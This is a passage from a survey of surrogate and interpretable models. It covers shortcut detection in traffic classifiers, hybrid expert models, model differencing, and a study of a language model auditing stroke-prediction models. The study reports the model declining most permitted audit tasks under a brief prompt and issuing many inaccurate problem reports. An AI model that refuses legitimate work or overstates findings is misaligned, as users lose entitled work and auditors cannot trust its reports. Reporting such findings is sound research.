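This confirmed that the forest could not recognise a realistic variation of the attack, but it did not match what the tree would have predicted. The new flows still had very large packets, so the tree's first test would have labelled them as Heartbleed. The forest must have depended on something else that the change removed, probably the long intervals between packets.

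### Two more tests on changed traffic

Another classifier trained on CIC-IDS-2017, nPrintML, receives the individual bits of packet headers as 4,480 features. Its F1 score and the fidelity of its tree were both 0.999. The tree's first tests used bits of the "time to live" field, a number that each router lowers by one as it forwards a packet. Computers typically start it at 64 or 128, which in binary are 01000000 and 10000000. The third bit of both is 0. After one router, they become 63 and 127, or 00111111 and 01111111, and the third bit is 1. The benign traffic came from inside the network that made the recording and the attacks came from outside, so this bit could separate them without any information about what the packets were doing.

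Jacobs and colleagues removed these bits and other prominent features, retraining each time. With only the optional fields of one header left, the F1 score was still 0.990. They then tested the original study's trained model on traffic from their own campus, which they had labelled with a rule-based detector. Its average recall over three classes was 0.315, about the same as random guessing. The model found only 14% of the campus port scans (searches for open services on a machine). The tree helped to explain this failure, since it identified port scans partly by the absence of a second packet, and most of the campus scans had one.

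The clearest confirmation came from Kitsune, a group of neural networks that scores how unusual traffic looks. Jacobs and colleagues examined how it detected Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices. Kitsune's output is a number, so they measured fidelity as R-squared, the share of the variation in its scores that the tree reproduced. This was 0.99 for the full tree and 0.94 after pruning to three branches. The small tree used only packet counts over two time windows. To test it, they spaced out the infected devices' requests and left the order of the packets unchanged. As the attack's volume fell, Kitsune's scores dropped into the range for benign traffic, as the tree had suggested. (Some benign traffic also got unusually high scores, possibly because Kitsune's features mix recent packets together.)

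### Why the classifier itself has to be tested

In all four cases, the researchers used the tree to form a hypothesis about the classifier, but the evidence came from tests on the classifier. High fidelity could not replace those tests. In the VPN recordings, byte 49 and many other bytes near the start vary together, so a network that uses any of them will give the same answers as a tree that uses byte 49. Distinguishing the network from the tree requires inputs that change one of these bytes and leave the others alone, and the dataset contains none. More rounds of Trustee wouldn't help, because it never creates new inputs.

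TREPAN does create inputs, and it would break up these coincidences because it draws each feature separately. Its inputs might have revealed that the network ignored changes to byte 49, but many of them would have been unrealistic sessions.

nPrintML still scored 0.990 when it was retrained without the time-to-live bits, which showed that the dataset contained other easy ways to separate the classes. It didn't show which of them the original model had used, because retraining produces a new model. Retraining is therefore the right test for deciding whether to discard a dataset, but deciding whether to switch off an installed classifier requires testing that classifier, for example by altering its input.

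*Patch Shortcuts* (2021) applies the same two steps to images. It uses an interpretable network to find small image patches that might act as shortcuts, then tests those patches on the original black-box model. Analysing the interpretable network takes less effort, and the second step checks whether the black-box model shares its weaknesses.

Jacobs and colleagues say that finding one shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but that failing to find any doesn't prove the model is trustworthy. A tree with very few tests doesn't prove that there is a shortcut, because the task may be easy.

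### What a small tree can leave out

Pruning branches by the number of inputs they handle works poorly for security, where the important cases are often rare. The Heartbleed branch appears among the top three only because the researchers had balanced the data. With 14 equally common classes, each makes up about 7% of the inputs, the share shown for that branch. In the original proportions, Heartbleed would make up well under one flow in 100,000, and its branch would rank near the bottom. Jacobs and colleagues advise balancing a dataset beforehand, but retraining the classifier on the balanced data, as they did here, also changes the classifier.

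A shortcut can also be spread thinly over many features. Suppose half the inputs are attacks, and a network takes a majority vote over 101 yes-or-no features, each of which independently matches the true label 60% of the time. The network will be right about 98% of the time. A tree that can test only three features per input will agree with the network on about 65% of inputs, and none of the three will look suspicious, though readers can tell from the low fidelity that the tree is missing something.

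There was no such warning in the VPN case. Any of several features was enough on its own, so a tree that used just one set of them had perfect fidelity. An operator who fixed only those three bytes would still have had an equally unreliable classifier.

Recognising a shortcut also takes expertise. Someone had to know what byte 49 contained and look through the recordings to see why it mattered. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that Trustee doesn't automate this and that they still need user studies with network operators.

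### Later uses and criticism

In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) object mainly to the need for an expert, because an explanation shows which features a model uses but not whether using them is harmful. Their method replaces the expert's judgement with a second, smaller dataset from a different setting. It trains a model, finds its five most important features, and retrains without each in turn. It then permanently removes the feature whose absence most improves performance on the second dataset, and repeats the process.

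They also tried this on a harder task with the VPN dataset, sorting VPN traffic into six kinds of service. A random forest had an F1 score of 88.0% on a conventional test split but only 11.0% on traffic recorded later. Using the method to remove the harmful features raised the second score to 43.7%. That is a large improvement, but it is still only about half of the original 88.0%, which was a poor measure of how well the forest could identify the services.

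On a dataset of Android apps, the method found a shortcut that its creators had apparently missed. A checksum, which should vary from packet to packet, was the same throughout each flow and so worked as an identifier. This supports automating the search, because an expert could easily overlook a checksum. However, Zhao and colleagues produced some of their changed settings by rewriting addresses and timestamps, which requires already knowing roughly where to look. The method also removes one feature at a time, so it can miss features that act as a shortcut only in combination.

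*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the data without first training a classifier. It also criticises the common practice of deleting suspect fields in advance, as in ET-BERT, a large model for encrypted traffic that excludes Ethernet and IP headers. The deleted fields may not be the ones that create shortcuts in a particular dataset.

Leaving them out did not make ET-BERT credible, according to Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*. They examined nine models from eight papers, including ET-BERT, with the help of Trustee. All nine had F1 scores close to 1, but they judged none of them credible and traced the problem to the training data in every case. The team that developed Trustee wrote this editorial, which was not peer reviewed, and chose the papers through an informal survey, so it can't show how common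 the problem is. They also write that a high-fidelity tree mimics the classifier's decision process "for all practical purposes", but their own test of the VPN network contradicts this.

The datasets are still in use despite these findings. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), which examines the VPN recordings for artefacts, describes them as a widely adopted benchmark.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), an earlier project whose authors include three of Trustee's developers, used the trees to decide what data to collect next. Trees extracted from four different classifiers all began with the same tests, which pointed to the time-to-live field. Nearly all the machines that generated benign traffic had the same value in that field because of the campus network's layout. After the researchers changed the data collection to remove this shortcut, the next trees revealed another, in a field that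 describes how much data a machine is ready to receive. They collected the data again, and the third set of trees showed no obvious shortcut.

LIME and SHAP, another method that explains individual predictions, gave results consistent with the first finding, but the researchers did not think those results were enough on their own to establish it. The four trees may match because the classifiers all learnt the same shortcut, or because the trees mostly describe the dataset they share. Either explanation would justify collecting better data, but only tests on each classifier could show which ones had used the shortcut.

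## Route, Interpret, Repeat: leaving the hardest cases to the network

The trees and automata described so far have to give an answer for every input, including those on which they copy the network badly. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement with a method called Route, Interpret, Repeat. It builds several small models, each for the inputs on which it can imitate the black box well, and leaves the remaining inputs to a network. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues hypothesise that a black box contains several simple models that apply to different parts of the data, so a single surrogate is unlikely to fit all the data.

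Unlike TREPAN or L*, the method reads the network's internal values and retrains its last layers, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs can't use it.

### How one round works

An image classifier first turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layers turn that list into an answer. Rules about the embedding would mean nothing to a reader, so the method translates it into concepts such as "grey legs". Where the images come with concept labels, as the bird photographs do, a classifier learns to predict each concept from the embedding. Where they don't, the method takes other images with and without the concept, fits a linear boundary between the two groups of embeddings, and scores a new image $x$ by

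$$c_i = \frac{\langle \Phi(x), q_i\rangle}{\lVert q_i\rVert^2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the embedding and $q_i$ is the direction that separates images with concept $i$ from images without it. Ghosh and colleagues discard concepts that score below a threshold of 70% in validation. Even so, a concept in a rule is only the output of a detector, which may be wrong about the picture.

Each round $k$ then trains two models together. The expert $g^k$ is a small neural network that predicts the answer from the concepts and gives each concept a weight. The selector $\pi^k$, also a neural network, reads the same concepts and outputs the probability that the expert should handle the input. At 0.5 or above the input goes to the expert, and otherwise it goes on to the next round. Training solves

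$$\min_{\pi^k,\,g^k} \; \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j L_j}{\zeta^k} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \zeta^k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \pi^k(c_j) \ge \tau^k,$$

where $m$ is the number of training inputs, $\zeta^k$ is the selector's coverage and $\tau^k$ is the minimum coverage for the round. Without the minimum, the selector could send the expert a handful of easy inputs and achieve a very low average loss.

The loss on one input is

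$$L_j = \ell\big(f^{k-1}(x_j),\, g^k(c_j)\big)\; \pi^k(c_j) \prod_{i<k}\big(1-\pi^i(c_j)\big).$$

The term $\ell$ is a distillation loss that mostly penalises the expert for differing from the current black box, $f^{k-1}$, with a nominal weight of 10% or 1% on the true labels. The remaining terms give the probability that the input reaches this expert. If the first selector passes an input on with probability 0.8 and the second accepts it with probability 0.9, the input has weight 0.72 in the second expert's training.

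To explain an expert's answer, the method keeps only the concepts with the highest weights and checks whether the expert still gives the same answer. If it doesn't, the method adds concepts with lower weights until it does, then writes the result as a logical rule. For some malignant skin lesions, one expert uses concepts that include a blue-whitish veil. For others, a different expert uses irregular streaks, dots and globules. Some rules are too long to be useful. With one of the two bird networks, an expert needed about 85 concepts on average to explain a golden-winged warbler.

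After training the expert, the method computes the residual,

$$r^k = f^{k-1} - g^k,$$

which is the difference between the two models' raw scores. It retrains the network's last layers to reproduce this difference on the inputs that no expert has taken, and the retrained network $f^k$ becomes the black box for the next round. Suppose a positive score means "disease". If the network's score is 4 and the expert's is 1, the new network has to output 3. But if the expert's score is 5, the target is −1, which means "no disease" even though both models gave the opposite answer. From the second round onwards, the experts therefore imitate a network that may differ from the original, and their rules describe the original only where the two still match.

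Ghosh and colleagues stop when the experts cover at least 90% of inputs or when the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%, because a network that inaccurate isn't a reliable teacher. They also stop if an expert would have too few inputs to learn from.

### Coverage over several rounds

If round $k$ takes a share $s_k$ of the inputs that remain, the share left unexplained after $K$ rounds is

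$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-s_k).$$

If each expert covers half of the remaining data, the unexplained share falls to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%. Three rounds therefore cover 87.5%. A fourth would pass the 90% threshold, but its expert would cover only 6.25% of the data.

In the experiments, the targets were minimum shares of the whole training set, not of the examples that remained. For chest X-rays they were 60%, 20% and 15%, and the three experts together covered 98% of the test images. For birds the target was 20% in each of six rounds, and total coverage was 90% or 95%, depending on the network. In the first bird round, the residual contributed more correct answers than the expert, but by the last round most came from the experts.

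### Results on birds, skin lesions and chest X-rays

The bird task is to identify which of 200 species a photograph shows. The skin task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and the X-ray task is to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The bird score is accuracy, and the medical scores are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The single interpretable model in the table has the same design as the experts but handles every input.

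| Task | Original network | Single interpretable model | Experts only (coverage) | Experts and final residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 (90%) | 0.84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 (95%) | 0.90 |
| Skin lesions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 (90%) | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.84 (94%) | 0.82 |
| Effusion | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 (98%) | 0.86 |

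The experts-only scores overstate the method's performance because they leave out the inputs the experts did not handle. Over all inputs, the system still clearly beats the single model on three of the five rows, but it does worse on the first skin collection, scoring 0.92 against the single model's 0.94.

The table also gives a rough accuracy for the final residual, which for birds with the convolutional network is about (0.84 − 0.90 × 0.86) / 0.10 = 66% on the images it handles. Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 76%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to these images being hard, since the original network classifies them poorly too.

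The results on photographs of 50 animal species show that difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The original transformer was 99% accurate, the experts were 97% accurate on the 94% of images they covered, and the full system was 94% accurate. The experts' mistakes account for about 2.8% of all images, so the final residual must have misclassified about another 3.2% of all images, roughly half of those it handled. The original network erred on only about 1% of all images, so even if all those errors fell among the leftover images, it would have misclassified only a sixth of them. Sending the leftovers to the original network would have raised the system's accuracy to at least 96%.

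These scores are weak evidence of fidelity, since accuracies of 84% and 88% on birds guarantee only that the system and the original network agree on at least 72% of images. To test fidelity more directly, Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt the embedding from the ten most important concepts and passed it through the original network's last layers. For birds with the transformer, this preserved about 90% of the network's accuracy above chance, compared with 75% for the single model's ten concepts. They also set the experts' ten most important concepts to zero, which cut accuracy by 53%. This drop shows how much the experts depend on those concepts, but the original network might not depend on them.

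A practical advantage of readable concepts is that a person can correct them. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced 20 detected concepts with the true annotations, only for birds that the last two experts handled, accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. This simulates a person who never mislabels a concept.

A follow-up, *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023), covers five chest conditions, using 220,763 X-ray images and 107 concepts. The experts matched or slightly exceeded the original network's AUROC on all five conditions while covering 90% to 97% of the images. For effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), adding the final residual lowered the AUROC to 0.01 below the original's.

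### Removing a shortcut

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the rules could expose the kind of shortcut Trustee looks for. They pasted land birds onto forest and bamboo backgrounds and water birds onto oceans and lakes, then trained a network to tell the two kinds apart. It was right on 96% of water birds shown on water but only 67% of those shown on land. For a water bird the network misclassified as a land bird, the extracted rule included "forest".

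The researchers then retrained the network with extra layers that remove background information from its embedding, and extracted new experts. These were about equally accurate on water birds on land and on water, at 89% to 91%. Their accuracy on land is evidence that the repair worked. None of their rules mentioned a background, but that is much weaker evidence, because the background detectors had fallen below the 70% threshold and the method had excluded those concepts from the experts' inputs.

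The experiment is also easier than most real cases because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, so they already had concepts for the backgrounds. If a shortcut has no matching concept, the rules can't include it.

### Who ends up in the residual

The inputs left at the end are the ones that the experts imitate worst, and the original network is often unreliable on them too. If they come from patients with a rare form of a disease, the people who most need an explanation get none. Small differences between groups also compound over the rounds. If the experts cover 50% of a group's remaining members each round, 12.5% of the group is unexplained after three rounds, compared with 34.3% if they cover 30% each round.

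High overall coverage can hide this. In the X-ray follow-up, the early experts tended to take all the images that showed disease and ignore the differences between them, so Ghosh and colleagues set a separate minimum for each class. Their formula multiplies the overall target by the class's share of the data. Only about 750 of the 24,000 test images show pneumonia, so a 50% target becomes a minimum of about 48% for images without pneumonia and less than 2% for images with it. The reported coverage for the pneumonia task is 97% of the test images, which leaves about 720 unexplained. Judging by that figure alone, most of the images with pneumonia could be among them.

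When the researchers adapted the system to X-rays from a second hospital, they again left out harder cases, transferring only the first three experts because the later ones handled harder images. The transfer took very little computation, and for two conditions the adapted experts scored about 5% higher than the original network did after the same extra training. But the experts' scores, too, cover only the patients they accepted.

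Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured how coverage varies between groups in rule-based hybrid models. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) introduced HybridCORELS, one of the methods they tested. An ordinary rule list ends with a default answer for everyone whom no rule covers, while a hybrid sends those people to a black box. One hybrid trained on the records of Florida defendants predicts no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, applies two similar rules, and leaves everyone else to a random forest. People sent to the forest can at least see that no rule applied to them, whereas the selectors in Route, Interpret, Repeat are neural networks and don't show why they route a case as they do.

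Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculated the share of people in each group whom the rules covered, then took the difference between the highest and lowest shares. They trained thousands of models with each of four methods on criminal-justice, income and employment data. In several cases the difference came close to 100 percentage points, meaning the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. The difference was usually largest when the rules covered between 25% and 75% of people overall. On the Florida data, one method generally gave African-American defendants lower coverage than other groups. Candidate rules had to apply to at least 1% of the data, so a group smaller than that could never have a rule of its own.

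When the researchers made HybridCORELS reject any rule list with a gap above five percentage points in training, the gaps also shrank on new data, with little change in accuracy and only slightly more rules. But the constraint did not make routing less arbitrary for individuals. Models of similar accuracy often handled the same person differently, with one applying a rule and another using the black box.

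A residual can still be useful if someone acts on it. A hospital could send the X-rays in it to a second radiologist instead of accepting the network's answer, which would give the patients a human explanation. This review would also help the hospital notice if one group of patients kept appearing in the residual.

### Describing where two models disagree

To investigate a hybrid's residual, a person needs to know what its cases have in common. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues describe where two models disagree by using a joint surrogate tree, which imitates both at once. The two copies share tests from the root down and separate only where one more test would perfectly divide at least one model's answers. Below that point, any two overlapping leaves, one from each copy, that give different answers yield a rule for a region of disagreement.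 In their breast-cancer example, a logistic regression and a random forest differ when one measurement is at least 116.05 but less than 118.85 and another is below 0.1.

Sharing tests keeps the description short. Over 26 pairs of models, the joint trees averaged 21 rules, compared with 337 for two separate trees. The rules were about as precise but found roughly 23% fewer of the disagreements. Results depended heavily on the models. For one pair trained on income data, 18 rules found 88% of the disagreements, and 96% of the inputs they flagged were real disagreements. For another pair, which disagreed on 11% of inputs, the rules found only 2% of the disagreements and were right 10% of the time, no better than flagging inputs at random. Haldar and colleagues also tested refining the tree in the regions where it predicts disagreement, which raised precision by about 11% and lowered recall by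 about 15%.

*Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis* (Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza, 2025) applies this method to a neural network that detects faults in a metro train's air compressor. It compares the network with a decision tree that learnt from the fault records rather than the network's outputs, so the tree is a second model rather than a copy. The researchers made the tree cautious by repeatedly increasing the penalty for missing a fault.

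| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tree right | 298,237 | 137 |
| Tree wrong | 3,737 | 1,279 |

The two models disagree on 3,874 samples, and the network is wrong on only 137 of those. Its other 1,279 errors, about 90% of the total, are false alarms that the tree repeats, so comparing the models can't reveal them. But the 137 include all 90 faults that the network missed, because the tree missed only one fault and the network caught it. The disagreements are therefore worth examining for a safety engineer, who worries more about missed faults than false alarms. Deé-Lukács and colleagues fitted rules to the 137 samples, and one rule describes a narrow range of oil temperatures combined with particular compressor pressures.

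### Correcting the input instead of the answer

Some hybrids let a network adjust the interpretable model's answer on every input. Biparva, Schoukens and Materassi (2026), in *The Tutor-Pupil Augmentation*, object that the network dominates wherever the interpretable model does badly, which is where a reader most needs to follow the reasoning. The same objection applies to a residual.

They propose leaving the simple model $f$ unchanged and training a network to make a small change $\epsilon$ to its input. The training loss is

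$$L = L_C\big(y, f(x+\epsilon)\big) + \lambda \lVert\epsilon\rVert^2,$$

where $L_C$ penalises wrong answers and $\lambda$ penalises large changes. In a two-feature example, a decision tree misclassifies the point (2.05, 1.50). The network moves it to about (2.04, 1.60), just across the tree's boundary, where the tree gives the right answer. Such changes raised test accuracy by about 13% on average, and their directions show where the boundary is misplaced.

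The approach is most convincing when the simple model is a scientific law. Biparva and colleagues simulated particles in a box and found that the ideal gas law, which treats particles as having no size, underestimated the pressure in small boxes. The network learnt to correct this mainly by reducing the volume given to the formula. This makes physical sense because particles that take up room leave less space to move in.

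It is harder to see how this would help a patient. The tree's explanation would apply to a version of the patient's record that an opaque network had altered. In a borderline case, where a tiny change can reverse the answer, the network would in effect make the decision.

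## A language model writes surrogates of stroke-prediction models

Unlike TREPAN or L*, a language model that can write and run code doesn't have to follow a fixed procedure. It can choose its own test inputs, fit a formula to the outputs and list whatever looks wrong. Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang tried this on medical models in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, a November 2026 preprint. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could request predictions from the models but couldn't see how they worked. Liu and Yang then checked whether it could describe each model, find its faults and pick out unexpected medical relationships.

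### Eight stroke models and 24 faulty copies

The data come from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Liu and Yang used the 11,749 patients who joined from January 1991 to March 1995 as the training set and the 7,686 who joined from April 1995 to May 1996 as the test set. Each record has 25 inputs, including age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and neurological signs. Half the models predict death within six months, and the other half predict death or dependency at six months.

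For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few pairwise interactions. People could read some of these models directly, but all of them were black boxes to Astra. Their AUROCs on the later patients ranged from 0.789 to 0.794, so on these data a hospital would have lost at most about 0.005 in AUROC by choosing a readable model from the start.

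They then made three faulty copies of each model by adding an error $\delta(x)$ to its output. The output is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a predicted risk $p$. Each copy has one of these flaws:

- An under-predicted subgroup has $\delta = -1$ for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. A risk of 50% becomes 27%.
- A reversed risk factor has $\delta = -2\,(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor at its reference value. If drowsiness raises the log-odds by 1.09, this subtracts 2.18, and drowsiness now lowers them by 1.09.
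- An implausible step adds or subtracts 1 above some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. One copy does this to everyone with a systolic pressure above 159.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws. Its only tool was a calculator that ran code Astra wrote and returned the model's log-odds for any patients Astra invented. The prompt asked for problems of these three kinds but didn't mention planted flaws.

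### The surrogate and the rules for judging it

Astra had to write its surrogate as

$$g(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_j \gamma_j \max(x_{i_j} - k_j,\, 0) + \sum_{u<v} \theta_{uv}\, x_u x_v.$$

The first sum contains the linear terms, and the second contains hinge terms, which are zero up to a knot $k_j$ and linear after it. If age has a linear coefficient of 0.02 per year and a hinge coefficient of 0.05 with its knot at 70, the log-odds rise by 0.02 a year before 70 and 0.07 a year afterwards. Two hinges can approximate a step, since $\max(x-69,0) - \max(x-70,0)$ rises from 0 to 1 between 69 and 70 and stays there. The products let the effect of one input depend on another.

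This form can't exactly express a rule with three conditions, or one that combines an age limit with another condition. Three of the eight planted subgroups have such rules, including people aged 80 or over with one type of stroke. But Astra also returned a separate list of problems, where it could state any combination of conditions.

Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first audit, in a private repository rather than a public registry. The surrogates had to reach a mean R-squared of at least 0.95 against the models' log-odds and fall no more than 0.02 below an analyst's formula. A reported subgroup counted as the planted one if the patients they shared made up at least half of all patients in the two groups combined, and if Astra put the error at −0.5 or lower. Astra had to name the right factor for a reversal, and the right input, direction and approximate position for a step.

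Every problem that Astra reported, planted or not, had to pass a separate check. A step or subgroup had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a risk factor reported as reversed had to lower the predicted risk on average.

While reviewing the set-up, the researchers found that the calculator's error messages could reveal the code that added the flaw, and they fixed this before any audits began. They later screened all 1,219 calls from the query-only audits and found no attempt to look inside the tool.

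### A closer match from a longer formula

The analyst fit a formula to the model's outputs by least squares, with two interaction terms and smooth curves for the continuous inputs. Astra's surrogates matched the models more closely on average than the analyst's formula did for all four model types.

| Audited model | R-squared, Astra | R-squared, analyst | Mean error in log-odds, Astra | Mean error in log-odds, analyst |
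|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

The neural networks were the hardest to copy, although the researchers had expected the trees to be. An error of 0.269 would turn a risk of 50% into about 57% or 43%, which could change a treatment decision that depends on a threshold.

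Seeing the weights hardly helped. For the two neural networks without planted flaws, mean R-squared was 0.951 when the calculator also held the weights and 0.947 when it returned only predictions. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) had reached the same conclusion in an earlier test on simulated patients. With the calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 audits of networks that had one, whether or not it could see the weights. Without the calculator, given a network of 3,457 weights and a one-sentence instruction, it recovered a planted interaction in only one of three attempts. It couldn't do the arithmetic, so it described the network's slope at a single point and applied that slope to every patient.

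The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. In the simulations without the calculator, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks under the one-sentence instruction, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. It declined none when the prompt included an extra paragraph with instructions to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue. The stroke audit used the same paragraph.

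### Can anyone read 128 terms?

Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42. The extra terms reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%. Liu and Yang say that people can test the result, but that a clinician can't read it at a glance.

The formula is somewhat easier to read than its length suggests. About 25 of its terms are products, and the other 100 or so each involve a single input. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no and need only one single-input term each. Most of the remaining 80 or so terms must therefore describe the other four inputs: age, blood pressure, hours since the stroke and the number of signs that doctors could not assess. That is about 20 terms per input, which a reader could draw as one bent line. The whole surrogate can then be read as 21 numbers, four graphs and about 25 products.

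The products are harder to interpret. If age appears in five of them, its graph shows the effect of age only for a patient whose five other inputs are all zero. A person with a spreadsheet can calculate any prediction, but few people could look at the formula and say which patients would get unusual predictions. The formula is easier to inspect than a neural network, but it isn't interpretable in the way a small tree is. The prompt allowed Astra as many terms as it needed, so we can't tell from the study whether it would still beat the analyst with only 42.

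### Did Astra correct its own drafts?

A formula of this length could come from one large regression or from several rounds of testing a draft against the model and revising it. Liu and Yang don't report which Astra did. They report a median of 12 calculator calls per audit (ranging from 7 to 21), but not what the calls were for.

They say that they have released every call, and those records could show whether Astra used disagreements to improve its surrogates. The calculator started afresh with each call, so an audit that tested a draft should contain a call with both the draft's terms and a request for the model's predictions. But neither of their papers reports a search for such calls, so this use of disagreements is not established. The high R-squared isn't enough to establish it, because the analyst reached 0.959 with a least-squares fit and no reported rounds of correction.

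In the simulations, Astra did use disagreements to find a fault. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated the deaths of women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra fitted a simple additive model to the network's outputs for invented patients, then looked for groups where the two models disagreed. It identified the affected group almost exactly in all six audits. The simple model was the standard for comparison, so a disagreement suggested a fault in the network rather than in the copy.

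### Finding the planted flaws

On the stroke models, Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68. All three failures were on the same model, a logistic regression for death in which the researchers had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest of the reversed effects, at 0.29 log-odds. The three audits of each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the result is better counted as 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%.

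One of the flaws Astra found reversed the effect of unconsciousness. Only 1% of patients were unconscious, and Trustee would probably have pruned a rule that applied to so few, because it ranks branches by how many inputs follow them. Astra could generate as many artificial records of unconscious patients as it needed.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and design the search itself, but its prompt named the kinds of problem to look for, and most of the flaws were large. The experiment doesn't show whether either would find a flaw that nobody had anticipated.

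### Many reports that failed the check

Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 655 (60%) failed the check. The researchers had expected at most 10% to fail. After seeing this result, they sorted the failures by what the model did.

| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but under 0.25 log-odds | Real for some patients only | Not found in the model |
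|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures are reports of small steps that do exist. The predictions of boosted trees and explainable boosting machines jump from one value to another, so such steps occur throughout these models. Astra listed about 20 problems per audit for them and 1.5 for the logistic regressions. The remaining 164 reports, 15% of those checked, described something the program could not find.

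Astra's claims about direction were less accurate than the overall figures suggest. Of its direction reports, 22 passed and 91 failed. Astra found a planted reversal in 21 audits, and those findings make up at least 21 of the 22 passes. When it reported that a risk factor worked backwards and nobody had planted that reversal, it was almost always wrong about the model's average behaviour.

An auditor can't rely on the order of the list either. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those 21, and in 11 it was not in the model. Testing each claim requires only more predictions and no patient outcomes. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should run these tests before a person reads the list.

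### A faithful copy includes the noise

A report can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about patients. Suppose taking aspirin before a stroke makes no difference to survival, but by chance the aspirin users in the training set died at a higher rate than the other patients. A flexible model may learn to predict a higher risk for aspirin users, and a faithful surrogate will do the same. More queries can't remove the error, because the model gives the same prediction for the same patient every time. Detecting the error requires outcomes from other patients.

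To test for this, Astra listed relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as holding if a regression on the later patients gave the same direction, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. They compared Astra's list with three others: the strongest candidates from a regression scan of the training data, the strongest interactions in the models, and random pairs of inputs. They also checked every candidate on the training patients and looked separately at those that passed.

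| Source | Held in later patients | Held, among those that passed the training check |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

Even if none of Astra's 601 relationships were real, about 15 would have held by chance, because the rule accepts a non-existent effect 2.5% of the time. Some of the 533 that failed may be real but too weak to detect in a test set of this size. An ordinary regression scan did about as well as Astra after the training check had filtered both lists. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

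Astra also gave a probability that each relationship would hold. These probabilities had a Brier score of 0.30 (the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result), which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Noise is easier to recognise in simulations because the true relationships are known. When Liu and Yang gave Astra networks trained on data with no planted relationship, it still listed three to eight unexpected relationships each time. The networks did contain these patterns, and Astra measured them correctly. Retraining did not reliably remove such artefacts. Three networks trained on different resamples of one group of simulated patients all learnt a negative interaction between the same two laboratory values, though the simulation contained no such interaction.

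### Programs learnt from labelled examples

Language models can also write complete classifiers that people can read. The systems below learn from true labels rather than a black-box model's answers, so they aren't surrogates, and their scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity. But they show how a language model can work in a loop that directs it to its mistakes.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, present CLIPPER, which asks a language model for one rule at a time. In each round, the language model sees up to 100 labelled examples and writes a rule as a short Python function. A conventional program then scores the rule on all the training data and changes the weights of the examples. If the rule covers positive examples with total weight $p$ and negative ones with total weight $q$, its vote in the final classifier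 is, apart from a small correction,

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

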